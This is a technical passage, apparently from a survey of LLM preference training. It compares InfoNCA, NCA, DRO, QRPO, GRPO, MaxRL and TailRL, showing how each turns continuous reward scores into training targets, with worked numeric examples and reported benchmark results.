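Chen and colleagues use the scores of $K$ responses to the same prompt and turn training into a classification problem. Suppose one of the $K$ responses came from the optimal policy and the others from the reference policy. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a given response is the one from the optimal policy is proportional to the exponential of its score. Their InfoNCA loss trains the implicit rewards to reproduce these chances, which serve as soft labels $w_i$:

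$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCA}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}w_i\,\log\frac{e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y_j)}},\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}}.$$

The number α is called the reward temperature. The sum in the denominator of $w_i$, divided by $K$, estimates $Z(x)$. Since the loss fits β times the log ratio to $r/\alpha$, the strength of the KL penalty is the product αβ. Setting α = 0.2 and β = 1 therefore matches the earlier examples.

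DPO is a special case. As α approaches zero, the soft label of the highest-scoring response approaches 1 and the others approach 0. With $K=2$, only the winner's term remains:

$$-\log\frac{e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)}}{e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)}+e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big).$$

For D and C, the winner's label is 0.78 at α = 0.2 and 0.99 at α = 0.05. With two responses and α above zero, InfoNCA is the same as the KL version of RPO with η = 1/α, so it uses only the score gap. With larger $K$, it still uses only the gaps between scores. Adding the same number to every implicit reward leaves the loss unchanged, so InfoNCA can lower the probability of every recorded response, as DPO can.

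Their other loss, NCA, fixes the level. Here the classifier sees a single response that came from either the optimal or the reference policy, with equal chances, and has to say which. The log-odds of the right answer are $\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so the implicit reward must match that quantity itself and not just its differences:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[w_i\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_i)\big)+\frac1K\log\sigma\big(-\hat r_\theta(x,y_i)\big)\Big].$$

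The first term pushes a response's implicit reward up in proportion to its soft label, and the second pushes it down by a rule that is the same for every response. The two pushes balance when $e^{\hat r_\theta}=Kw_i$. The table shows both losses on the example. A positive push raises the implicit reward.

| Response | Soft label | InfoNCA, initial push | NCA, initial push | NCA, final probability ÷ reference probability |
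|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.2) | 0.016 | −0.23 | −0.12 | 0.06 |
| B (0.6) | 0.117 | −0.13 | −0.07 | 0.47 |
| C (0.7) | 0.193 | −0.06 | −0.03 | 0.77 |
| D (0.95) | 0.674 | +0.42 | +0.21 | 2.70 |

The last column matches the optimal policy exactly because these four responses are the only possible ones and the reference policy gives them equal probability. Real data don't meet these conditions. UltraFeedback's responses, for example, come from 17 different models, so the average of their exponentiated scores isn't an estimate of the reference policy's $Z(x)$. The soft labels also don't change if all four scores rise or fall together, and the largest label is never below $1/K$. As a result, NCA never trains the model to make the best recorded response less likely, even if all four are worse than what the model would write on its own.

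Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback. In human comparisons with a DPO model trained on one pair per prompt, NCA won 59.4% and InfoNCA won 56.9%. Both also scored higher on MT-Bench (7.52 for NCA and 7.63 for InfoNCA, against 7.34 for DPO). But both losses used all four responses to each prompt, as did the DPO model trained on three pairs per prompt, described earlier. That model won 58.1% against the one-pair model, only 1.3 points less than NCA.

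A further experiment also suggests that much of the gain comes from the extra responses. With just two responses per prompt, InfoNCA still had their scores but performed almost the same as DPO, reaching 7.38 on MT-Bench and 90.7% on AlpacaEval, compared with DPO's 7.34 and 90.6%. Going from two responses to four raised the average across both benchmarks and both losses from 81.9 to 83.5 (with MT-Bench rescaled to 100). But extra responses don't reliably help, since neither DPO on all six pairs nor RPO on four responses showed a clear benefit.

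NCA had its clearest success on data without scores. Chen and colleagues trained models on UltraInteract, a dataset of preference pairs for reasoning tasks, and gave the chosen response a label of 1 and the rejected response a label of 0. With these labels, the chosen response's probability has a finite target, which is double its reference probability at β = 1, while the rejected response's probability falls without limit. DPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average over eight reasoning, coding and mathematics tests from 24.5% to 25.5%, and NCA raised it to 35.7%. For a larger Mixtral model, DPO lowered the average from 56.3% to 50.1%, and NCA raised it to 57.9%. The probability of the chosen responses rose under NCA and fell under DPO. Setting a target for each response can therefore help even when the feedback contains no magnitudes.

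### Regression on an estimated Z

Once there is an estimate of $\beta\log Z(x)$, least squares is a simpler alternative to classification. The obvious estimate from $K$ scored samples is

$$\hat V(x)=\beta\log\Big(\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{r_i/\beta}\Big),$$

and the policy can then fit each implicit reward to $r-\hat V$. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) proposes this under the name A\*-PO. It samples from the reference policy before training to compute $\hat V$ for each prompt, then runs the regression on fresh responses from the current policy. A more recent method, OAPL, from *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026), computes $\hat V$ from each new group of samples and uses a slightly outdated copy of the policy as the reference.

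As β approaches zero, $\hat V$ approaches the highest score in the group, and as β grows, it approaches the average. For the four example responses, these limits are 0.95 and 0.61, and $\hat V$ is 0.752 at β = 0.2. So only the best response in a group can avoid a negative target when β is small, but every above-average response has a positive target when β is large.

The estimate is biased because the logarithm of an average is not the average of the logarithms. If a developer computes $\hat V$ from two responses drawn at random from the example's reference policy, it averages 0.683 over all possible draws instead of 0.752. C's average target is then +0.017 instead of −0.052, so training would on average raise C's probability when it should lower it. More samples reduce the bias. An upper limit on the scores, such as 1 for a share of tests passed, also reduces it by limiting how much one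 rare response can add to $Z(x)$. With the unbounded scores of a typical reward model, sampling has the $10^{40}$ problem.

### Training a second network to predict Z

User feedback usually comes with one response per prompt, which rules out any estimate from a group. For this case, Richemond and colleagues proposed Direct Reward Optimisation, or DRO. A value network $V_\phi(x)$ reads the prompt and predicts $\beta\log Z(x)$, and trains alongside the policy on a shared squared loss:

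$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DRO}}(\theta,\phi)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-V_\phi(x)-\hat r_\theta(x,y)\big)^2\Big].$$

They prove that the optimal policy and the true $\beta\log Z(x)$ are the only pair that minimises this loss, provided that the data cover every response the reference policy could generate. This is because a loss of zero means $\pi_\theta=\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp((r-V_\phi)/\beta)$ for every response, and these probabilities add up to one only if $V_\phi=\beta\log Z$.

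With one response per prompt, the data come nowhere near that condition. If C is the only recorded response, a value of 0.752 with an implicit reward of −0.052 gives zero loss, but so does a value of 0.7 with no change to the policy. More responses per prompt help less than one might expect. If the value network could choose the best $V$ for each prompt independently, the remaining loss for $K$ responses would be

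$$\min_V\sum_{i=1}^{K}(r_i-V-\hat r_i)^2=\frac1K\sum_{i<j}\big[(r_i-r_j)-(\hat r_i-\hat r_j)\big]^2.$$

The right side is the least-squares loss on score gaps, summed over all pairs. DRO therefore uses the level of a score only because the value network must generalise across prompts. For example, the network must learn that easy prompts usually produce high scores, so a 0.7 on such a prompt is lower than expected.

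The experiments suggest that predicting a value for each prompt matters. Richemond and colleagues trained T5 models on UltraFeedback, using scores with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and had Google's PaLM 2 compare the responses. In shorter runs with a 770-million-parameter model, DRO beat the starting model 76.6% of the time. This win rate fell to 72.1% when DRO used one value per batch instead of one per prompt, and to 55.5% when the policy and the value predictions shared one network. Separate networks are therefore important, but they require more memory and tuning, which offline methods are supposed to reduce.

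Richemond and colleagues mainly compared their method with KTO, which needs labels. They labeled a response desirable if its score was above the average of its batch.

| Comparison | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DRO against the starting model | 78.9% | 81.5% |
| KTO against the starting model | 67.5% | 78.2% |
| DRO against KTO | 63.4% | 57.5% |

The standard deviations for the direct comparisons were about one percentage point, so DRO's lead is real in this setting, though it was smaller for the larger model. Richemond and colleagues tried three penalty strengths for KTO and report using a default for DRO, but in their later tests this default was also the best of the three for DRO at the smaller model size. KTO did best at the largest value they tried, so a larger one might have narrowed the gap.

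The comparison also changed both the loss and the feedback. KTO had only binary labels and a threshold that ignored differences between prompts. DRO accepts a thumbs-up as a score of 1, so running it on the same labels would have measured the value of the scores directly. Richemond and colleagues acknowledge that they tested small models on few tasks.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning* (2024) extends the idea to the steps within a response. Its method, OREO, trains a value network to predict, at each point in a solution, the reward still to come minus β times the remaining log ratios. When the final answer is wrong, a sharp drop in the predicted value can show where the solution went wrong, so training doesn't have to lower the solution's probability evenly along its length.

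### Replacing scores with quantiles

Quantile Reward Policy Optimization, or QRPO, which Matrenok and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, removes the need to estimate $Z(x)$. They begin by grouping responses that have the same score. The sum over all texts then becomes an average over scores:

$$Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}=\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big],$$

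where $r$ is the score of a random response from the reference policy. Computing $Z(x)$ therefore requires only the distribution of these scores, not the texts. That distribution differs between prompts and is usually unknown, but a transformation can give it a known shape. QRPO replaces each score with its quantile, the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher:

$$q(x,y)=\Pr_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r(x,y')\le r(x,y)\big].$$

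If scores are continuous, the quantiles of the reference policy's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the prompt. The average is then an easy integral:

$$Z_q=\int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt=\beta\big(e^{1/\beta}-1\big).$$

This value is exact and the same for every prompt. The loss is the squared difference between the target and the implicit reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{QRPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(q(x,y)-\beta\log Z_q-\hat r_\theta(x,y)\big)^2\Big].$$

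The algorithm does most of its extra work before training:

1. Score every training response and compute its probability under the reference policy.
2. For each prompt, sample $n$ reference responses from the reference policy and score them too.
3. Set each training response's quantile to the share of the $n$ reference scores that are no higher than its own.
4. Minimise the loss by gradient descent, starting from the reference policy.

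The training responses can come from anywhere, including the reference responses themselves, and a prompt needs only one of them.

At β = 0.1, $Z_q$ is about 2,203 and $\beta\log Z_q$ is 0.770, so a response gains probability only if it scores above about the 77th percentile of the reference policy's responses.

| Quantile | Target | Final probability ÷ reference probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.520 | 0.006 |
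| 0.50 | −0.270 | 0.07 |
| 0.75 | −0.020 | 0.82 |
| 0.90 | +0.130 | 3.7 |
| 1.00 | +0.230 | 10 |

The largest possible gain is a factor of about 1/β, here 10. Matrenok and colleagues relate this to best-of-$N$ sampling, in which a model writes $N$ responses and returns the one with the highest score. QRPO's optimal policy is close to best-of-$N$ with $N=1/\beta+1$, so β = 0.1 is like choosing the best of 11. This interpretation of β doesn't depend on the units of the scores. If a judge uses a narrow range of scores for conversation and a wide one for programming, the quantiles still have the same spread on both, so one β can work for both.

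The quantile is still an estimate. With ten reference responses, the estimate for a response at the 90th percentile has a standard deviation of about 0.095. At β = 0.1, an error of that size changes the target probability by a factor of 2.6 in either direction. This error is large but bounded, unlike the error in an estimated $Z(x)$. Matrenok and colleagues found that performance rose steadily with more references when the training responses came from the reference policy. When they came from a stronger model, one to three references were nearly enough, because most of the training responses scored above all the references.

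### What quantiles discard

Quantiles preserve the order of the scores but not their spacing. In the example, the quantiles of A, B, C and D are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so the gaps of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.25 between scores all become 0.25. At β = 0.2, the optimal policy for these quantiles is the same one that IPO reaches from all six preference pairs, with 21% for C and 72% for D. If C had scored 0.94 instead of 0.7, the optimal policy for the raw scores would give C 44% and D 47%, but D would still get 72% under the quantiles because they would not change.

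QRPO takes a numeric score for each response but uses only the order of the scores. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a family of open Swiss language models trained with QRPO, lists this as an advantage because human rankings can replace the scores. Unlike an ordinary ranking, QRPO also compares each response with the model's own responses. This distinguishes a pair in which both responses are better than the model's usual ones from a pair in which neither is, but it doesn't distinguish a prompt where the model's responses are all excellent from one where they are all terrible.

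Quantiles do not even preserve the order of responses that score above the best reference. A response that barely beats that reference and one that beats it by a wide margin both have a quantile of 1. Matrenok and colleagues list this as a limitation for models that improve far beyond their starting point, and suggest repeating the procedure with the improved model as the new reference.

Ties cause a different problem. Suppose 80% of the reference policy's solutions to a hard programming problem pass no tests. A solution that passes none scores at least as high as 80% of the references, so its quantile is 0.8. That is above 0.770, the dividing line at β = 0.1, so QRPO would make the failed solution 1.35 times as likely. The mistake occurs because the formula for $Z_q$ assumes evenly spread quantiles. If the other 20% have no ties, the correct dividing line is 0.836, and the failed solution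 should become less likely. Matrenok and colleagues derive a separate version of QRPO for scores with few possible values, but they treat the share of tests passed as continuous in their experiments. A developer with many tied scores should use the separate version or drop problems on which nearly all the references fail.

The reward can also be a function of the quantile, $f(q)$. For any $f$ with a finite integral, this gives $Z=\int_0^1 e^{f(t)/\beta}\,dt$, which can be computed numerically once for each β. Taking $f(t)=\log t$ makes the optimal policy exactly best-of-$N$. The inverse of the normal distribution function gives bell-shaped rewards, with wide gaps at the extremes and narrow ones in the middle. But $f$ is the same for every prompt, so it can't restore the spacing of the original scores. Matrenok and colleagues prove that when β is small, all functions in a broad class of increasing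 functions lead to the same optimal policy after β is rescaled. In preliminary runs, the logarithm did slightly worse than plain quantiles.

### How well QRPO works

Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO, SimPO and REBEL. They trained 225 models with each method, varying the learning rate, β and the source of the training responses, and chose the best model on validation data. For the chat tasks, ArmoRM scored the responses for all four methods. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval.

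| Model and dataset | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 47.7% | 49.2% | 46.3% | 50.6% |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 39.4% | 47.0% | 39.5% | 49.8% |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 42.1% | 44.0% | 40.7% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8% | 38.8% | 31.5% | 38.8% |

QRPO had the highest length-adjusted win rates with Llama, but with Mistral it was level with SimPO on both datasets and with DPO on UltraFeedback. Without the length adjustment, it trailed DPO by 3.2 and 2.3 points on the two datasets with Mistral. Each of these win rates has a standard error of 1.7 or 1.8 points, so these differences could easily be due to chance. QRPO also showed a weaker length bias than DPO and SimPO.

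The LeetCode experiment is closer to the situation this method was designed for, because the share of tests passed is measured rather than judged.

| Method | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.9% ± 0.5 |
| SimPO | 22.3% ± 1.4 |
| REBEL | 26.1% ± 1.8 |
| DPO | 30.2% ± 1.4 |
| QRPO | 32.7% ± 1.0 |

QRPO leads DPO by 2.5 points. If the ranges are standard deviations over three runs, as they are for the chat rewards, a t-test gives a p-value of about 0.07, so the lead is plausible but could be due to chance.

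Matrenok and colleagues attribute the result to the information that the other methods lose when they reduce scores to preferences. REBEL's results make this doubtful. Unlike DPO, REBEL uses the size of every score gap, but it scored four points lower than DPO on LeetCode and did worse in three of the four chat comparisons, nearly tying in the other. QRPO, like DPO, discards the size of the gaps, so its advantage more likely comes from giving each response its own target or from putting all prompts on the same scale. Training REBEL on gaps between quantiles would help separate these explanations, because it would have the common scale but not the individual targets.

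In the chat experiments on Magpie-Air, Matrenok and colleagues used a single reference response per prompt. A quantile estimated from one reference can only be 0 or 1, so the method that did best with Llama on this dataset was trained on binary labels. The label was 1 if a response scored at least as high as one sample from the model itself, and 0 otherwise. On UltraFeedback they used three references, which allow four values.

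These labels differ from those a fixed threshold produces because the threshold is the score of a random reference response, which adapts to each prompt and varies between similar prompts. A response at the 80th percentile gets a label of 1 about 80% of the time, and a squared loss fits the average label. Over many similar prompts, the model can therefore recover something close to the full quantile. The experiment still gives no evidence that chat training needs finely graded scores.

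Matrenok and colleagues did not test QRPO against DRO, KTO or NCA, which also train on responses scored one at a time. They left out DRO because it trains two networks together and has no open implementation. They left out KTO partly because it had performed worse than DPO and SimPO in earlier work.

### QRPO in a full-scale model, and its replacement

The developers of Apertus applied QRPO to models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, using ten reference responses per prompt. A reward model scored responses on ordinary topics. On controversial topics, a language model rated how well each response followed a charter of Swiss constitutional values, on a scale from 1 to 9, and the developers averaged the ratings, weighting each by its probability. In their tests, QRPO and DPO did about equally well at 8 billion parameters, and QRPO did better at 70 billion. These results are useful evidence at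 a larger scale than the original experiments, but not an independent replication, because the Swiss AI Initiative supported both projects.

They also divided β by the length of the response, which improved both QRPO and DPO. With their setting of β = 5, the average value after division was about 0.03. At that value, a response must be above roughly the 89th percentile to gain probability, so it has to match or beat at least nine of its ten references. This threshold depends on length. For a 50-token response, the divided β is 0.1 and the threshold is the 77th percentile, while for a 1,000-token response they are 0.005 and the 97th. At the 90th percentile, the short response would therefore gain probability while the long one would lose it. The targets remain consistent with probabilities that add up to one if length and quality are unrelated, but not in general.

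The next version of the model was again trained on pairs. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a preference stage that uses DPO, offline and then online for the 70-billion-parameter model and only online for the 8-billion-parameter one. The scores are as finely graded as before. For the offline data, a judge rates four aspects of each response from 1 to 5. The developers take the probability-weighted average of the possible ratings for each aspect, then average across the aspects. They use the resulting scores only to pick the best and worst response to each prompt. In online training, the 8-billion-parameter model generates 12 responses per prompt, of which 10 go unused.

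This stage raised the average score on the developers' own set of benchmarks from 49.3% to 54.8% for the smaller model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the larger one. In describing the stage, Xu and colleagues don't say why they replaced QRPO with DPO. The gains don't show that DPO is the better objective, because the new models also had a different judge, different prompts and a preceding stage of reinforcement learning, and most of their preference training used fresh responses. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, fresh responses had helped DPO far more than raw scores did.

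## How does online reinforcement learning use continuous rewards?

An offline loss has to encode the score somehow, as a label, a target or a weight. In online reinforcement learning the score can simply multiply an update. Suppose the aim is to raise the average score of the policy's own responses to a prompt. The gradient of that average with respect to the policy's parameters, θ, is

$$\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y|x)\,r(x,y)=\sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y|x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\big].$$

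The last step uses the identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$. The factor $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the change in the parameters that makes response $y$ more likely, and the score scales that change. Computing this gradient doesn't require differentiating the score, so the score can come from a unit test, a judge or a runtime measurement, and it can take any value. Methods built on this identity are called policy-gradient methods. The oldest, REINFORCE, dates from 1992.

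If all the scores are positive, this update pushes up the probability of every response it samples, and pushes harder for higher scores. The update is correct on average but very noisy. Subtracting a baseline from the score removes much of the noise, and it leaves the average update unchanged as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the response. The score minus the baseline is called the advantage.

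### Advantages from a group of responses

RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) both get their baseline by sampling a group of $N$ responses to the same prompt. RLOO compares each response with the average of the others, which works out as $N/(N-1)$ times its distance from the average of the whole group, $\bar r$. GRPO takes the same distance and divides it by the group's standard deviation, $s$:

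$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}}=\frac{N}{N-1}\,(r_i-\bar r),\qquad A_i^{\text{GRPO}}=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}.$$

In practice, GRPO adds a tiny constant to $s$ to avoid dividing by zero. For a group made up of the four example responses, the average score is 0.6125 and the standard deviation is 0.27.

| Response | RLOO, raw scores | GRPO, raw scores | GRPO, threshold 0.65 | GRPO, threshold 0.9 | GRPO, threshold 0.1 |
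|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.2) | −0.55 | −1.53 | −1 | −0.58 | 0 |
| B (0.6) | −0.02 | −0.05 | −1 | −0.58 | 0 |
| C (0.7) | 0.12 | 0.32 | 1 | −0.58 | 0 |
| D (0.95) | 0.45 | 1.25 | 1 | 1.73 | 0 |

With raw scores, B is almost exactly average, so the update barely changes its probability. A threshold of 0.65 gives B the same negative advantage as A, and C the same positive advantage as D. This difference matters more as training continues, because the baseline moves with the policy. Once the policy's average score exceeds 0.7, C is below average, and training on raw scores starts to make it less likely. With the 0.65 threshold, C and D have the same advantage however good the policy becomes.

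Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the scores. If all four scores were ten times larger, RLOO's advantages would also be ten times larger, but GRPO's would not change. As with score gaps, this evens out a judge's uneven use of the scale, but also real differences between prompts. Every response in a group has the same divisor, so GRPO preserves the relative spacing of their scores, which QRPO's quantiles discard.

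The scale problem is older than language models. DeepMind's early Atari agents, from 2013 onwards, had to learn dozens of games whose scores differed by orders of magnitude. The developers replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative one with −1 so that one learning rate would work for all the games. They acknowledged that the agent could then not distinguish large rewards from small ones. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost at least 200, but the agent received a reward of 1 for either.

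PopArt, which Hado van Hasselt and colleagues introduced in 2016, made the clipping unnecessary. It keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the values the network has to predict, and trains the network on the normalised values. Whenever those statistics change, it adjusts the network's last layer so that the unnormalised predictions stay the same. Overall performance did not drop without clipping, and on some games the agents behaved quite differently. GRPO's division serves a similar purpose, but GRPO computes the statistics afresh for each prompt.

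### Groups with no signal

The last column of the table contains only zeros because all four responses pass a threshold of 0.1. Each response's label therefore equals the group's average, and the policy learns nothing from the group, although one response scored 0.2 and another 0.95. The same happens when every response fails.

With pass-or-fail rewards, all $N$ responses in a group often get the same label. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$, this happens with probability $p^N+(1-p)^N$. For groups of eight, that is under 1% when the policy succeeds half the time, 43% when it succeeds 10% or 90% of the time, and 92% when it succeeds 1% of the time.

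Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's account of runs on one or a few GPUs, describes the extreme case, in which the model could not do the task at all and the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps. Verma adds that the problem also grows in successful runs. As the model improves, it passes every attempt at the easy prompts while still failing every attempt at the hardest, so learning depends on a shrinking set of prompts in between. The average reward flattens, which is easy to mistake for convergence. The better diagnostic is the share of groups whose scores are all equal, split into all right and all wrong.

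Even that share can be misleading. Verma nearly stopped training a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics because 70% of the steps showed zero reward and zero loss, but the model was learning steadily from the rest.

A graded reward keeps a group informative for longer because two wrong answers can receive different scores. It doesn't help when the scores are still tied, as when four programs all pass none of ten tests. Verma instead fixed the stalled run by starting with an easier task, and some algorithms keep sampling until a group contains both passes and failures.

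### Trials of graded against pass-or-fail rewards

Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter vision model to use image tools, such as zooming, rotating, and drawing points or lines on a chart. A first stage of GRPO rewarded correct use of the tools, and a second rewarded correct answers. For the drawing tools, they compared two versions of the first-stage reward. The pass-or-fail version gave credit only for a mark within 10 pixels of the right place. The graded version gave

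$$\max\Big(0,\;1-\frac{d}{T}\Big),$$

where $d$ is the distance from the right place and $T$ is a tolerance. For a vertical line, $T$ is a quarter of the image's width. On a chart 512 pixels wide, a line 64 pixels off therefore earns 0.5 under the graded reward and nothing under the other.

The model used the point-marking tool 0.23 times per sample with the pass-or-fail reward and 0.643 times with the graded one. This difference is what one would expect if most groups gave no training signal under the pass-or-fail reward. A point placed at random on a 512-by-512 chart lands within 10 pixels of a target about once in 830 tries, so about 98% of groups of 16 would contain no success and therefore give no signal.

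The effect on answers was much smaller, with accuracy on ChartQA-Pro, a test of questions about charts, rising from 37.9% to 39.1%. More tool calls are also not necessarily better. In a separate comparison, the training data that gave higher accuracy on rotated documents (79.4% against 67.1%) also led to fewer tool calls (4.26 against 6.98). The two drawing rewards differ in leniency as well as in grading, so a pass-or-fail reward with a radius of 50 pixels might have started the learning just as well.

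Dong and colleagues kept a pass-or-fail reward for rotating and flipping, where an image is either upright or not. Their zooming reward also seems to have been pass-or-fail in practice, since they set a threshold of 0.5 on an overlap score and their illustration converts the scores into rewards of 0 and 1. Accuracy on a visual search test rose from 42.9% to 46.3% when they changed the overlap score so that it penalized generous crops less. This gain was larger than the one from graded rewards for the drawing tools, though on a different benchmark, and it came from a better choice of which attempts to count as good.

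*Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (Plashchinsky, 2025) used PPO to train GPT-2 models of 124 and 774 million parameters with either a pass-or-fail reward or a graded one. The five tasks included naming a colour mixture, giving an antonym and copying a text exactly. The pass-or-fail reward required an exact match or, for one task, a fixed template. For the graded reward, a separate network turned the model's output and the answer of a stronger model, gpt-4o-mini, into vectors. The reward was the cosine similarity of the two vectors, with negative values set to zero. Each run used 100,000 responses.

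The pass-or-fail reward stayed at or near zero on all five tasks. The similarity reward rose to between 0.7 and 0.8 for antonyms, between 0.6 and 0.8 for copying, and about 0.4 for rewriting positive sentences as negative ones. The two rewards can't be compared directly, because a model can reach a similarity of 0.7 on the copying task without making a single exact copy. Plashchinsky doesn't report how often the similarity-trained models passed the exact-match test. On the rewriting task, the model's outputs became almost deterministic while the score stopped rising, which suggests that it had found a template that scored moderately well for any sentence.

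The experiment shows convincingly that an untrained model can't learn from an exact-match reward, because its reward stays at zero. It is weaker evidence that the model learned the tasks from the similarity reward. The stronger model's answers were available for every prompt, so the natural first step would have been to train the model to imitate them. After that, the exact-match reward might have risen above zero.

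Both trials test rewards so strict that responses rarely succeed. Graded rewards add less when a group usually contains both good and bad responses. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, online DPO beat GRPO on open-ended instructions, even though it used the scores only to pick the best and worst responses.

### What a pass-or-fail reward leaves undetermined

Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that a pass-or-fail reward doesn't determine the policy, even when training succeeds completely. With a threshold of 0.65, a policy that always answers with C, one that always answers with D and one that alternates between the two all earn the maximum reward of 1, although their average underlying scores are 0.7, 0.95 and 0.825. The starting point, the optimiser and chance determine which of these policies training reaches.

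A KL penalty settles the matter in theory, because it keeps C and D in their reference proportions. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, the reference policy restricted to successful responses. Of all policies that always succeed, it is the closest to the reference. For β above zero, the optimal policy's success rate is

$$\mu=\frac{p_0\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-p_0+p_0\,e^{1/\beta}},$$

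where $p_0$ is the reference policy's success rate. To reach 90% success, β should be about 0.45 if the reference succeeds half the time, but 0.23 if it succeeds 10% of the time. The same β therefore asks for different things on easy and hard prompts.

Training may not get close to the filtered model. Matching that model requires giving every successful response the right probability, whereas repeating one successful response is easy to learn and scores just as well. Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, that count as successful if the first and last symbols match. The policy chooses each symbol by looking only at the one before it, so it cannot in general make the third symbol match the first. At β = 0.2, training puts 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1, it puts 97% on 000 alone. Another policy with the same limitation comes almost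 twice as close to the filtered model, but it scores lower on the objective because it succeeds less often.

The argument is qualitative, and a language model is far more flexible than this toy policy. But a policy without the toy policy's restriction also collapsed when trained with a very small β, which suggests that the path of training is a second cause. The prediction also fits the results of several studies of pass-or-fail training. In these studies, the trained model does better with one attempt per problem, but with many attempts it solves fewer problems than that gain would suggest, and sometimes fewer than the model it started from.

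A continuous reward removes the ambiguity but does not protect variety. In the example, only one policy maximises the average raw score, and it always answers with D. When only the average score counts, a policy gains nothing from keeping a small chance of an unusual response, even one that might turn out to be excellent. Two recent methods change what the policy maximises to preserve the probability of such responses.

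### MaxRL: counting rare successes for more

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts with pass-or-fail rewards. If the policy succeeds on a prompt with probability $p$, ordinary reinforcement learning maximises $p$. The paper's method, MaxRL, aims to maximise $\log p$ instead, as supervised learning does when it fits correct answers. This changes the gradient from $\nabla p$ to $\nabla p/p$, so a prompt with a 1% success rate gets 50 times the weight of one with a 50% rate.

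The logarithm has a useful expansion:

$$\log p=-\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}.$$

The chance that $k$ attempts all fail is $(1-p)^k$. Maximising $\log p$ minimises the sum of these chances over every $k$, each weighted by $1/k$. Ordinary reinforcement learning minimises only the $k=1$ term.

The gradient of $\log p$ equals the average of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ over successful responses, so it can be estimated by sampling $N$ responses and averaging over the $K$ that succeed. REINFORCE adds up the same terms but divides by $N$. If no response succeeds, the update is zero, so the average update matches only the first $N$ terms of the expansion, not the whole series. Sampling more responses therefore changes the objective, whereas in REINFORCE it only reduces noise.

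With a baseline, MaxRL's advantage becomes $(r_i-\bar r)/\bar r$, which differs from GRPO's only in dividing by the group's average reward instead of its standard deviation. For the 0.65 threshold, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the two methods give the same advantages. For the 0.9 threshold, MaxRL gives D an advantage of 3 and the others −1, while GRPO gives 1.73 and −0.58.

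The table shows the average weight each method gives a prompt, which is the number that multiplies $\nabla p$. The values are for groups of 16 and leave out GRPO's other features, such as its limit on the size of each update.

| Success rate | RLOO | GRPO | MaxRL | Exact $\log p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 3.9 | 14.9 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 1 | 3.7 | 14.0 | 100 |
| 10% | 1 | 2.8 | 7.9 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
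| 90% | 1 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 99% | 1 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

GRPO gives the same extra weight to hard prompts and to prompts the policy has nearly mastered, while MaxRL favours only the hard ones. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports that, on mathematical reasoning, MaxRL models needed up to 20 times fewer attempts than GRPO models to get the same results when a perfect checker picked out the correct answer.

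### TailRL: every threshold at once

To apply MaxRL to a continuous score, a developer could choose a threshold and count everything above it as a success, with all the losses that entails. Ramasubramanian and colleagues use every threshold instead. For scores between 0 and 1, the average score is the area under the curve of the probabilities of exceeding each threshold τ:

$$\mathbb{E}[r]=\int_0^1\Pr(r>\tau)\,d\tau.$$

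Their method, TailRL, takes the logarithm of each probability before averaging, just as MaxRL does with its single one:

$$J_{\text{TailRL}}=\int_0^1\log\Pr(r>\tau)\,d\tau.$$

If no possible response reaches 1, the integral stops at the highest score that one can reach, which is 0.95 in the example.

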